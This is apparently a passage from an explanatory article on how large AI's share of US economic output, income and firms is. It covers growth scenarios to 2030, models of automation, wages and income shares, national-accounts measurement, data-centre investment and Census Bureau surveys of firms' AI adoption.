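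To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professional writing tasks. He left out a third, in which programmers' productivity rose by 56 percent, because it tested a very narrow task. Aghion and Bunel include it, which raises the average from 27 to 40 percent. All three experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, so even the higher average is weak evidence about current systems.

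Aghion and Bunel think AI could plausibly add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual TFP growth. At the low end, its effect would hardly be visible in the statistics. At the high end, it would more than double the recent rate of TFP growth in the United States, which is still short of the three to five times that Brynjolfsson and colleagues require for transformative AI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

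Korinek and colleagues build their three scenarios by choosing low, middle and high values for the same inputs. The scenarios start in mid-2026 with the same affected and diffusion shares but different cost savings.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion share | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Performed share | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost per instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
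| Part of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Share of income earned by the tasks AI automates | 1% | 4% | 12% |

Korinek and colleagues don't publish the last row, but it follows from their equations. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27 percent of all labour task instances, which is nine tenths of the 30 percent it performs. People used to earn 16 cents of each dollar of national income for that work. AI does it at less than half the cost, and buyers order more of it but spend less on it overall. This reduces the work's share of each dollar from 16 cents to about 11, and a higher return on capital raises it to 12.

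The rest of capital's 55 cents goes to ordinary capital, such as warehouses and trucks. Its share rises from 40 cents before AI to 43 afterwards, because AI makes capital in general scarcer and more valuable. So even with growth of 15 percent a year, the work that AI does by itself earns about an eighth of national income. AI contributes much more to growth than its income suggests, because lower costs also benefit everyone who buys the work or does something that depends on it.

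In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of all labour tasks. All of these are in cognitive occupations, which make up 62 percent of the total, so AI performs 48 percent of cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues are therefore correct that AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* is also correct that it performs nearly a third of the economy's work.

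In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults about their own expectations and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, very close to the middle scenario, but the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, and 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

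### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues do not extend the model beyond 2030, mainly because it has no advances in robotics. They also leave out recessions, financial crises, political reactions and catastrophic risks. The model excludes the possibility that many people lose their jobs to AI and spend less, leading other firms to lay off staff too.

Research plays a small part in the model's results. For each year, the model sets the research budget at the same fraction of GDP with or without AI, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. The model also omits some of the feedback by which better research would speed up automation. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound. According to Anthropic, more than one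 economist who reviewed a draft argued that AI could accelerate technological progress by more.

The reviewers had other objections that remain unresolved. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink, and thought they might grow. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understates effects already visible in the data. Several asked for a clearer statement that the model ignores demand from data centre construction. The model also doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives only a rough picture of how losing a job harms them.

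The results depend heavily on how readily investors supply more capital, which Korinek and colleagues say they have not measured. In the extreme scenario, AI raises 2030 GDP by 21 percent if capital responds slowly and by 43 percent if any amount is available at the usual return. The starting labour share of 60 percent is also a conventional value, and Axios reports a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

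The model also assumes that AI and human work on the same task are no easier to substitute for each other than work on two different tasks. It uses the same elasticity of 0.5 between a contract reviewed by AI and one reviewed by a lawyer as between a contract review and a roof repair. Most clients would surely substitute one review for the other more readily than a review for a repair. If so, cheap AI reviews would take business from lawyers, and AI's share of both work and income could grow faster than in the scenarios.

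The assumed cost savings may also be too low. The scenarios begin with savings of 0.30 to 0.45 per instance, based on field trials and leading firms. An estimate based on conversations with Claude is 1.6, which would mean doing about five times as much for the same cost. Greater savings would raise output but, with an elasticity of 0.5, reduce AI's share of spending on the tasks it already does.

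### Half the tasks for a tenth of the income

AI in these scenarios is at most about twice as productive as people at the tasks it performs. Its share of work and its share of income differ far more when AI is extremely cheap.

Suppose people do all the work in an economy, spending is split equally across tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. AI then takes over half of the tasks at one hundredth of what people would charge at current wages. Capital is freely available, so AI can supply as much of this work as anyone wants at that price. Everyone who loses work finds a job in the other half of the tasks.

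AI's work is priced at a hundredth of people's work. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers want ten times as much of it, because ten is the square root of one hundred. Those ten units together cost a tenth as much as one unit of human work, so AI receives $0.10 for every $1.00 that goes to people, or about 9 percent of all spending.

To find total output, set it at 1 at the start, with people producing 0.5 units of each half. Afterwards they produce 1 unit of their half, because twice as many of them work there, and AI produces 10 units of the other. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

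1 ÷ (0.25/1 + 0.25/10) = 3.6.

Output has risen about 3.6-fold, and people receive 91 percent of it. If AI worked for free, so that its half of the economy became unlimited, the second term would vanish and output would reach 4. AI cannot raise output any further by producing more in its half, because the human half now limits the total.

AI performs ten of every eleven units of work in this economy, or 91 percent, for 9 percent of the income. Much of the increase in output is extra bookkeeping of little use to anyone, which is why its price is so low. Valuing output at the old prices would overstate the gain, showing an elevenfold rise.

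The table shows how AI's share of income depends on its cost and the share of tasks it takes over, again with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Share of the original tasks that AI takes over | AI's share of income if it costs half as much as people | AI's share of income if it costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 3% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 75% | 68% | 23% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% |

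AI that costs half as much as people receives most of the income once it has taken over about 59 percent of the tasks. If it costs a hundredth as much, it must take over about 91 percent. As AI gets cheaper, it can therefore need to take over more tasks to reach a threshold based on income. Capital's share of income may rise while AI spreads to new tasks where it is moderately cheaper than people, then fall if AI keeps getting cheaper without spreading further. *AI and Scale*, a study of computer vision in US firms, projects such a pattern for that technology, with labour's share of income first falling and then recovering as computing costs decline. Real wages rise throughout the projection.

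### Farming and seventy years of automation

Farming shows how an industry can be mechanised, essential and a small part of GDP at the same time. In the early nineteenth century most American workers worked on farms. Today a combine harvester does the work of dozens of people, and farming accounts for only about 1 percent of US GDP. Nobody could live without food, but farmers can supply a little more of it cheaply, so the price stays low. Buyers spend the savings on things whose supply is harder to expand, such as medical care and housing.

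Machines do dominate farming. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts capital's share of agricultural income at 65.5 percent in 2021, far above its share in the economy as a whole. If an observer in 1850 had defined mechanisation as dominant once it earned most of the national income, it still would not qualify today, though it would have qualified long ago if the test were whether cities would starve without tractors.

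The comparison with farming is imperfect. Farming's share of the economy would have shrunk even if food had not become cheaper relative to other things, because demand for food grows more slowly than income. Demand for AI's work may not be limited in this way. AI can also move from one kind of task to another, while farming meets a fixed set of needs.

Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern across US business. They estimate that machines performed 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. The falling cost of the tasks machines already performed offset most of the effect of new automation on capital's share.

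This is the best historical evidence that a share of tasks and a share of income can move separately. The income figures come from official statistics, but the estimates of automated tasks are unusually uncertain. Jones and Tonetti made those estimates, which they call their "heroic measurement", by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period.

Automation still mattered a great deal for growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that US business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023 if firms had kept the 1950 division of tasks between people and machines. They find that automating a task brings hardly any gain at first, because firms switch when the machine costs about the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves by several percent a year while people improve slowly.

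### Why growth might accelerate slowly

Jones and Tonetti use this history to ask how far AI could raise growth. They begin with an extreme case in which AI does some tasks for free, in unlimited amounts, while the people and machines in the rest of the economy stay where they are. Output is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where s is those tasks' original share of GDP and σ is the elasticity. The table applies the formula to three cases.

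| Work that becomes free and unlimited | Gain in GDP, elasticity 0.2 | Gain in GDP, elasticity 0.3 | Gain in GDP, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% |
| A third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% |

A gain of 100 percent is a doubling. The earlier example, with the same elasticity and the same half of the economy, produced a fourfold increase because displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's calculation omits this movement of workers, so it understates the gain for any economy that can re-employ them.

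Conversable Economist cites a gain of 19 percent for half of all inputs, from Jones's 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, as a sign that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. But that figure depends largely on the elasticity. Raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5, well within the range of published estimates, increases the gain from 19 percent to 100 percent.

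Automation also spreads to new tasks over time, so Jones and Tonetti simulate the whole process. In their model, automation raises output, some of which pays for research, and the resulting ideas make further automation possible. They run the model with two sets of assumptions.

In the first scenario, machines keep improving at the pace they have in US business since 1950, which is 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth accelerates slowly, reaching 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3 percent.

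On the second path, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, gaining 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so this result only means that the model stops applying. This path also begins with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about double the usual US rate, so the economy is not on it so far.

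The paper's numbers differ between versions. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and projected incomes 19 percent above trend in 2060, rather than 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a version in which the elasticity is 0.2 and growth on the fast path reaches 13 percent by 2040. Growth is faster in that version than in the March one even though the elasticity is lower, so other assumptions must have changed too.

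The blog's author nevertheless expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and says the disagreement is about robots. On this view, the elasticity between tasks matters little once people no longer do the slow ones. Jones and Tonetti say that some work seems likely to need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog's author expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires.

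Jones and Tonetti would agree that growth explodes if machines can do everything. Their slow path comes from extending a historical trend whose data end in 2023 at the latest, before AI agents could do long projects alone. This limits its use for office work, where AI has since improved rapidly. For physical work, the trend still seems a better guide than a forecast of general-purpose robots within four years. Jones argues that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back total output, are gone, so rapid progress in offices would not be enough to speed it up. Jones also points out that self-driving cars have already taken more than 20 years since the early prize competitions.

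### When no task is left to people

As long as people do some essential work, cheap AI can make that work more valuable. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) consider what happens when AI can do everything. They divide work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in O\*NET. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank these pieces by how much computation a machine needs for each, and in their model the limit of what machines can do rises steadily.

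The outcome for wages depends on the hardest tasks. If task complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very hard, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, perhaps because human brains have finite computing power, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, because machines can then do every task and nobody will pay a person more than a machine costs.

Wages can also fall before that point. As machines take over more tasks, displaced workers crowd into the remaining ones. Eventually there are more people than those tasks require, and some must compete directly with machines for automated work, which pulls down wages for everyone. Capital accumulation pushes wages up, since more machines make the remaining human work scarcer by comparison. Korinek and Suh describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. In the example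 with half the tasks automated, wages more than tripled because capital was available without delay.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, never all | Rise at roughly the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
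| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long series of hard ones left | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

Growth in the AGI scenarios is up to about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario. The burst of automation is the hardest case in which to judge whether AI has come to dominate the economy. Wages would fall much as they would on the path to full automation, so for some years observers might be unable to tell from wage statistics which of the two was happening.

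Scarce resources such as minerals could make matters worse for workers. Korinek and Suh find that if these resources limit growth, the economy can end in both stagnation and collapsed wages. Automating research can instead raise the return to every input, including labour.

Society could also reserve some work for people even though machines could do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing after full automation became technically possible. In the earlier example, if people kept 10 percent of the original tasks and AI did the rest at a hundredth of the cost, 53 percent of income would still go to people.

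## AI's share of output in the national accounts

The US national accounts, the official statistics used to calculate GDP, have no entry for AI. AI companies and their customers belong to dozens of industries, from cloud computing to professional services. Estimates of AI's share of US GDP therefore have to combine other data, and they can be less than 1 percent or more than half.

| What "AI's share" could refer to | Size relative to US GDP |
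|---|---|
| Value added in developing and running AI, 2025 | 0.8% |
| Spending on data centres and their equipment, late 2026 | 2.5% |
| Extra GDP that results from the boom in that spending, late 2026 | 0.3% |
| Output of all firms that use AI, judging by their employment | 32% to 78% |

The last row is the least informative about AI. Its range comes from surveys with different estimates of how many people work for firms that use AI, and it assumes that those firms' share of output is similar to their share of employment. The row counts the entire output of each firm, even that of a bakery that once used a chatbot to write its menu.

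### Value added and double counting

Companies report their sales more often than their value added, so people tend to estimate the size of the AI sector from sales. Doing so counts some output several times, because AI firms buy a lot from each other. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 of electricity and rents computing power to a model developer for $60. The developer sells access to its model for $100 to a software firm, which turns it into a coding assistant and sells that for $150. The three companies' sales total $310, but their combined value added is $140, which is the final $150 minus the $10 of electricity.

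| Firm | Sales | Purchases from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $60 | $10 | $50 |
| Model developer | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Software firm | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| Total | $310 | $170 | $140 |

Sales come to more than twice the value added because all three firms' sales include the price of the computing power. Real revenue figures also have this double-counting problem. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* puts the revenue of 34 AI start-ups at about $80 billion, with 89 percent of it going to Anthropic and OpenAI. But the list includes Cursor, whose coding tool runs partly on other companies' models, so some dollars are counted twice.

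If a law firm buys the coding assistant, the statistics on final spending also don't show the $150 separately. It becomes one of the firm's costs, and GDP counts it only as part of the fees that clients pay.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, base their estimate on electricity use rather than sales figures. They estimate how much power AI data centres in the United States use, convert that to hours of chip time, and value those hours at rental prices, which gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assume that half of it went into research and training, which they count as investment, and that the other half served users. They multiply the users' half by 1.5 to reflect what AI companies charge on top of the cost of computing. They then add the two parts and subtract $12 billion for power and $11 billion for labour, which gives an "AI GDP" of $251 billion, about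 the revenue of US passenger airlines.

Ordinary value added includes wages, so we have to add the $11 billion back to compare the figure with official GDP, which gives $262 billion. TechInformed reports that $412 billion of capital spending by five technology companies equalled 1.31 percent of US GDP in 2025, which implies a GDP of about $31 trillion. AI's value added was therefore about 0.8 percent of GDP. If it grew by 145 percent again in 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, it would reach roughly $640 billion, a little under 2 percent.

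This estimate depends heavily on the even split between training and use, for which there is little evidence, and on the 1.5 markup. It also leaves out companies that design and make chips. Including them would raise the figure, but only by the part of their work done in the United States.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the companies producing AI models now account for "a noticeable fraction of software industry gross output". Gross output is close to sales because it includes the value of what a firm buys from other firms. AI developers spend so much on computing power that their share of the industry's value added, which excludes those purchases, is probably smaller than their share of its gross output.

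### Investment in AI is not output produced by AI

Suppose the cloud company now builds a data centre for $200, paying $150 for chips from Taiwan and $50 to local builders. The accounts record $200 of investment and subtract $150 of imports, so GDP rises by $50. The builders produced all of that $50, because the data centre isn't open yet and AI has not contributed anything. A country could spend a tenth of its GDP on data centres while AI did hardly any of the country's work.

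Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) puts US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. This spending has already surpassed that of the telecom boom of the late 1990s. The AI buildout could eventually require 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, according to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026).

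Carollo and colleagues looked at individual projects. A Chinese news report on their paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), gives the main figures. Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. These plans cover several years of building, so they are a poor guide to spending in any one year. Based on projects announced by May 2026, Carollo and colleagues expect data-centre investment to exceed $880 billion a year, over 2 percent of GDP, by the end of 2027. Furman's total is already almost that high, probably because it includes computers unrelated to AI.

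Many of the planned data centres could open late or not at all. Some local governments have restricted them because of the power and water they need, and the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

### The contribution to growth, net of imports

To estimate how much the boom has raised GDP, Furman counts only spending above its 2015–2022 trend, since companies would have bought some computers anyway. This excess reached 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that imports made up 75 percent of it, with a much higher share for computers than for construction. That leaves an estimated contribution of 1.3 × 0.25, or about 0.3 percent of GDP.

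Furman then runs the same spending through the Federal Reserve's main economic model, in which a boom also raises interest rates and discourages other investment. He again finds that data centres raised output by about 0.3 percent. Since the boom began in mid-2024, this amounts to less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year, in an economy that grows about 2 percent a year. Including the extra spending caused by higher share prices doubles the total effect to 0.6 percent.

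The result depends most on the import share. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, which would raise the direct contribution from about 0.3 to 0.65 percent of GDP. But Furman notes that the trade data suggest a share even higher than 75 percent.

A year earlier Furman had estimated a much larger effect, that the US economy would hardly have grown in the first half of 2025 without data centres. He subtracted the investment but not the imports that came with it. Fortune (2025) also quotes a caution from the time that other sectors would have grown faster without the boom, which might have made up for about half of the lost growth.

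Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent $840 billion on data centres every year, that spending would remain a large part of GDP but add nothing to growth. In Furman's projection, holding the extra spending at 1.6 percent of GDP leaves GDP about 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028, and the effect then levels off.

Researchers also disagree about which spending to include. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade. According to the Richmond Fed, the St. Louis Fed includes research and development but not power facilities. Both lists contain a lot that isn't AI, such as payroll software and office computers. Soto and colleagues find that their categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the net figure varied considerably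 from quarter to quarter because imports arrived unevenly.

### Prices and productivity in the Federal Reserve paper

Carollo and colleagues find that the boom has raised prices as well as spending. Memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards have become more expensive. Consumer prices for a category that includes computers, cameras, televisions and software rose by nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 percent a year in the previous three years. Part of the increase came from software, perhaps because companies are passing on the cost of new AI features. The effect on overall inflation is noticeable but limited so far. Part of the rise in AI spending reflects higher prices rather than more equipment.

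Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, but find that the effects so far are small. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, and they attribute this mostly to factors that predate generative AI. The effect may be small partly because only about 10 percent of workers use AI for work every day. Effects on jobs also appear small and mixed, although one study they cite found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to comparable workers. The paper came out in November 2026, but most of its analysis was finished in June.

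Other evidence mostly supports this reading. Federal Reserve research attributes much of the pickup to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour, according to the International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, dates the acceleration in labour productivity from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and credits about half of it to the production and use of software. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI and found that the trends in each group have stayed relatively consistent over time.

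The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since the arrival of generative AI, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But the sector includes companies that make AI and whose sales have soared, so its productivity could have risen sharply even if AI had not made any of their customers more productive.

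Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, compared industries in the sectors that used AI most with all other industries. After 2021, total factor productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in the AI-intensive group than earlier trends would predict. This effect looks too large to come from AI. The data end in 2023, and a sector counted as AI-intensive if at least about 7 percent of its firms used AI in 2022. Unless those firms were very large, their productivity would have had to grow implausibly fast to raise the whole sector's annual growth by 2 points. When Highfill and Samuels instead grouped sectors by AI use in 2018, the effect fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They present the results as preliminary.

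### Income shares and the rental price of AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues look for signs that AI is spreading through the wider economy, instead of measuring the AI sector. They treat AI as a form of capital made up of software, data and computing power, and propose two diagnostics: the share of income that AI capital earns and the price of renting it.

The income share depends on how readily firms substitute AI for labour. In their model,

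AI capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (wage ÷ rental price of AI)^(σ − 1),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the rental price halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 2, AI capital's income doubles relative to labour's. If σ is 0.5, it falls by 29 percent, even though firms are using more AI. A small or shrinking income share therefore doesn't show that AI has stopped spreading.

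The rental price helps tell these cases apart because it shows how strong the incentive to adopt AI has become. It has to cover the owner's required return, the wear on the equipment, and the fall in the equipment's purchase price over the year. (The draft's main formula subtracts the fall in price, but the derivation in its footnote implies it should be added.) Suppose $10,000 of AI capital must earn 5 percent, loses 20 percent of its value to wear, and gets 30 percent cheaper to buy each year. The owner has to charge $5,500 a year. A year later, equally good capital costs $7,000 and rents for $3,850. The rental price has fallen by the same 30 percent as the purchase price, so economists can track the cost of AI capital from the prices of AI services, without knowing what a data centre cost.

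Cloud computing distorts capital's measured share of an industry's income. If a law firm buys its own servers and AI software, the purchase counts as investment, and the income from it goes to the legal industry. If the firm rents them through a subscription, the fee counts as an ordinary business expense, and the income goes to the software industry. Every law firm in the country could therefore adopt AI by subscription without changing capital's measured share in the legal industry. A few companies also make most of the investment in leading models, so figures for the whole economy may mainly reflect how those companies operate.

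Bontadini and colleagues' trial price index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of how firms substitute between inputs are less encouraging, because they are consistent with firms having spent too little on reorganising work and with weak links that limit how much cheap AI can add to output.

### What the accounts leave out

About half of American adults used AI outside work in 2025, according to a survey that Carollo and colleagues cite, and many of them paid nothing. Suppose the model developer in the earlier example rents another $20 of computing power to serve free users. The cloud company's value added rises by $20 and the developer's falls by $20, so GDP stays the same. Korinek and McKelvey's method captures this free use because it measures computing rather than sales.

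Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors developed an alternative measure called GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits. They estimate what a free product is worth to people by running experiments that ask them to choose between keeping it and giving it up for a payment. If 100 million people would each want $20 a month to give up a free chatbot, for example, it would be worth $24 billion a year, or a little under 0.1 percent of US GDP. We can't simply add this to AI's share of ordinary GDP, because GDP values everything else at its price, even products like running water, which most people would demand far more than their water bill to give up.

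GDP also omits unpaid household work. If someone uses AI to complete a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP falls by $200, even though the return still gets done. If enough households did this, AI could replace paid services and appear in the statistics only as a decline in other industries. A proposal from Brookings, the Washington research institute, would have statistical agencies keep separate accounts of the time households spend using AI.

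Software that companies write for themselves counts towards GDP as investment. Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, call this own-account software, as distinct from software that companies buy. Nobody sells it, so statisticians value it by what it cost to make, which is mostly programmers' pay. Suppose a bank used to need ten programmers for a year, at $150,000 each, to write a program. With AI, it needs two programmers and $100,000 of computing. The bank gets the same program, but recorded investment falls from $1.5 million to $400,000. Recorded real output also falls, unless the official price index reflects the lower cost of writing software. AI's growing share of programming could therefore appear as a decline in software investment.

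### How far revenue can lag behind the amount of work

Quality change probably creates the largest gap between what AI does and what the accounts record. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Korinek and McKelvey found a similar rate using the prices AI companies charge. For models of a given ability, the price per token (a fragment of a word) fell about 35-fold a year, but answers became 2.2 times as long, so the effective price fell about 16-fold.

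If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, an AI company has to do 13 times as much work each year to keep its revenue constant. The table assumes that its revenue doubles every year. In the middle row, statisticians assume that the price of AI falls by 25 percent a year, which is already unusually fast for an official price index.

| Relative to the first year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
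| Revenue | 2 | 4 |
| Real output if prices fall by 25% a year | 2.7 | 7 |
| Real output if prices fall 13-fold a year | 26 | 676 |

After two years, the quality-adjusted amount of AI work has grown nearly 700-fold, while revenue has only quadrupled. Even the official figure for real output would miss almost all of this growth. AI's share of GDP at current prices follows revenue, so it can fall when AI's price drops faster than its use grows.

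Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI GDP in the United States rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, a sixfold increase at current prices. Valued at 2023 prices, AI's output in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, roughly the size of the whole US economy. The $31 trillion figure is weak evidence that AI already dominates output, because hardly anybody would have bought so much AI at 2023 prices. Much of the additional work AI does is also worth little to its users. For instance, some use a powerful model for trivial tasks, and a higher benchmark score may not make a model more useful at work.

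Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the improvement in quality would have added 4 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2025 if all of it had passed into final goods and services. They present this as an upper bound and do not claim that official GDP is far wrong today. Earlier research found that mismeasurement of the internet was real but too small to explain slow productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to be harder to measure in future because it may replace human labour, whereas users' time and attention limited the value of earlier digital technology.

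### What statistical agencies are doing

The 2025 major revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, classifies AI as a type of software and recommends that countries show it separately within software investment. It also treats data as an asset that firms produce, including data they collect for their own use. Once countries adopt these rules, which will take years, their accounts should show how much firms invest in AI software, but not how much work AI does or how much of a bank's output depends on it.

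The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, lists its work on AI on its *Digital Economy* page, along with its economists' experimental estimates of the data that firms create for themselves. The usual way to measure AI itself would be a satellite account, a separate set of figures that collects the relevant parts of many industries and uses the same methods as GDP. BEA has produced satellite accounts for the digital economy, which made up 10 percent of GDP in 2022, and for the marine economy, which made up 1.8 percent.

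*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes a method the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) could use. Statisticians would choose the products that count as AI, estimate what part of each official product category they make up, and then calculate the value added and employment involved. The second step is the hardest because every relevant category mixes AI with other products. The official tables are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of circular saw blade, but they have no category for AI chips or AI software. BEA would have to rely on company reports or buy private data, and it would also need new price indexes. Government surveys could add questions about AI, but it would take many years to get usable figures from them.

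BEA's director, Arora (2026), nevertheless announced in June that it would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. Arora lists data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use among the activities that contribute to AI production. If BEA includes construction, its figure will combine the value added of AI companies with that of the firms building their data centres, and could rise quickly during a building boom even if AI use did not increase.

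## AI's share of firms, sales and profits

The national accounts don't show which firms depend on AI, so most reports on its spread count the firms that use it. These counts can include both a firm where one employee writes adverts with a chatbot and a firm run entirely by AI. Five measures cover the range between these extremes.

| Measure | Latest figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
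| US firms that use AI at all | 25% in early November 2026 | How much they use it |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% in late 2025 | How many of their staff use it |
| US firms that use AI in most of their work | No direct figure; 8% used it in four or more business functions in late 2025 | How much of each function AI does |
| Firms whose products depend on AI | Nearly 20,000 businesses that take payments through Stripe | Their share of all firms or sales |
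| Firms that AI runs with few or no staff | Isolated cases | The total number |

### The Census Bureau's survey

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, as Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Each business takes part once every twelve weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". A roofing firm that used AI only to write adverts could honestly answer no. By this measure, adoption rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

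Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and expense software, considered the official figures implausibly low. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the rate among its own customers at 46.6 percent and attributes the difference to the methods. The Bureau has since broadened its question to cover AI in "any of its business functions", and the rate rose sharply to about 18 percent, so almost half of that figure came from the new wording.

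The Bureau also added a supplement to the survey between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the supplement's data up to January and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one function. These firms accounted for 32 percent of employment, so they had about twice as many workers on average as firms without AI. The employment-weighted figure is a better guide to how many people work at firms that use AI, though it includes workers who don't use it themselves.

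Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the supplement covers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Sales and marketing was the most common. The remaining 43 percent, about 8 percent of all firms, are the best available stand-in for firms that use AI in most of their work, but a poor one. Four functions out of 15 is far from most, and AI may do very little within each. A small shop, on the other hand, may have only three functions in total, so it could use AI in all of them and still not be counted. Asking how many people use AI would help. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, by the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, asked firms what percentage of their staff use AI and how often.

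The latest adoption rate is 25.0 percent, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier. Both figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which collects the Bureau's results. Firms' plans have predicted the trend well. Bonney and colleagues reported that firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, and in July it was just under that. A Federal Reserve note (2026) found the same for the first half of 2025.

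The Bureau changed its wording again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. The rate fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and then rose to 25.0, so any effect of the change was probably small.

### Why other sources give higher rates

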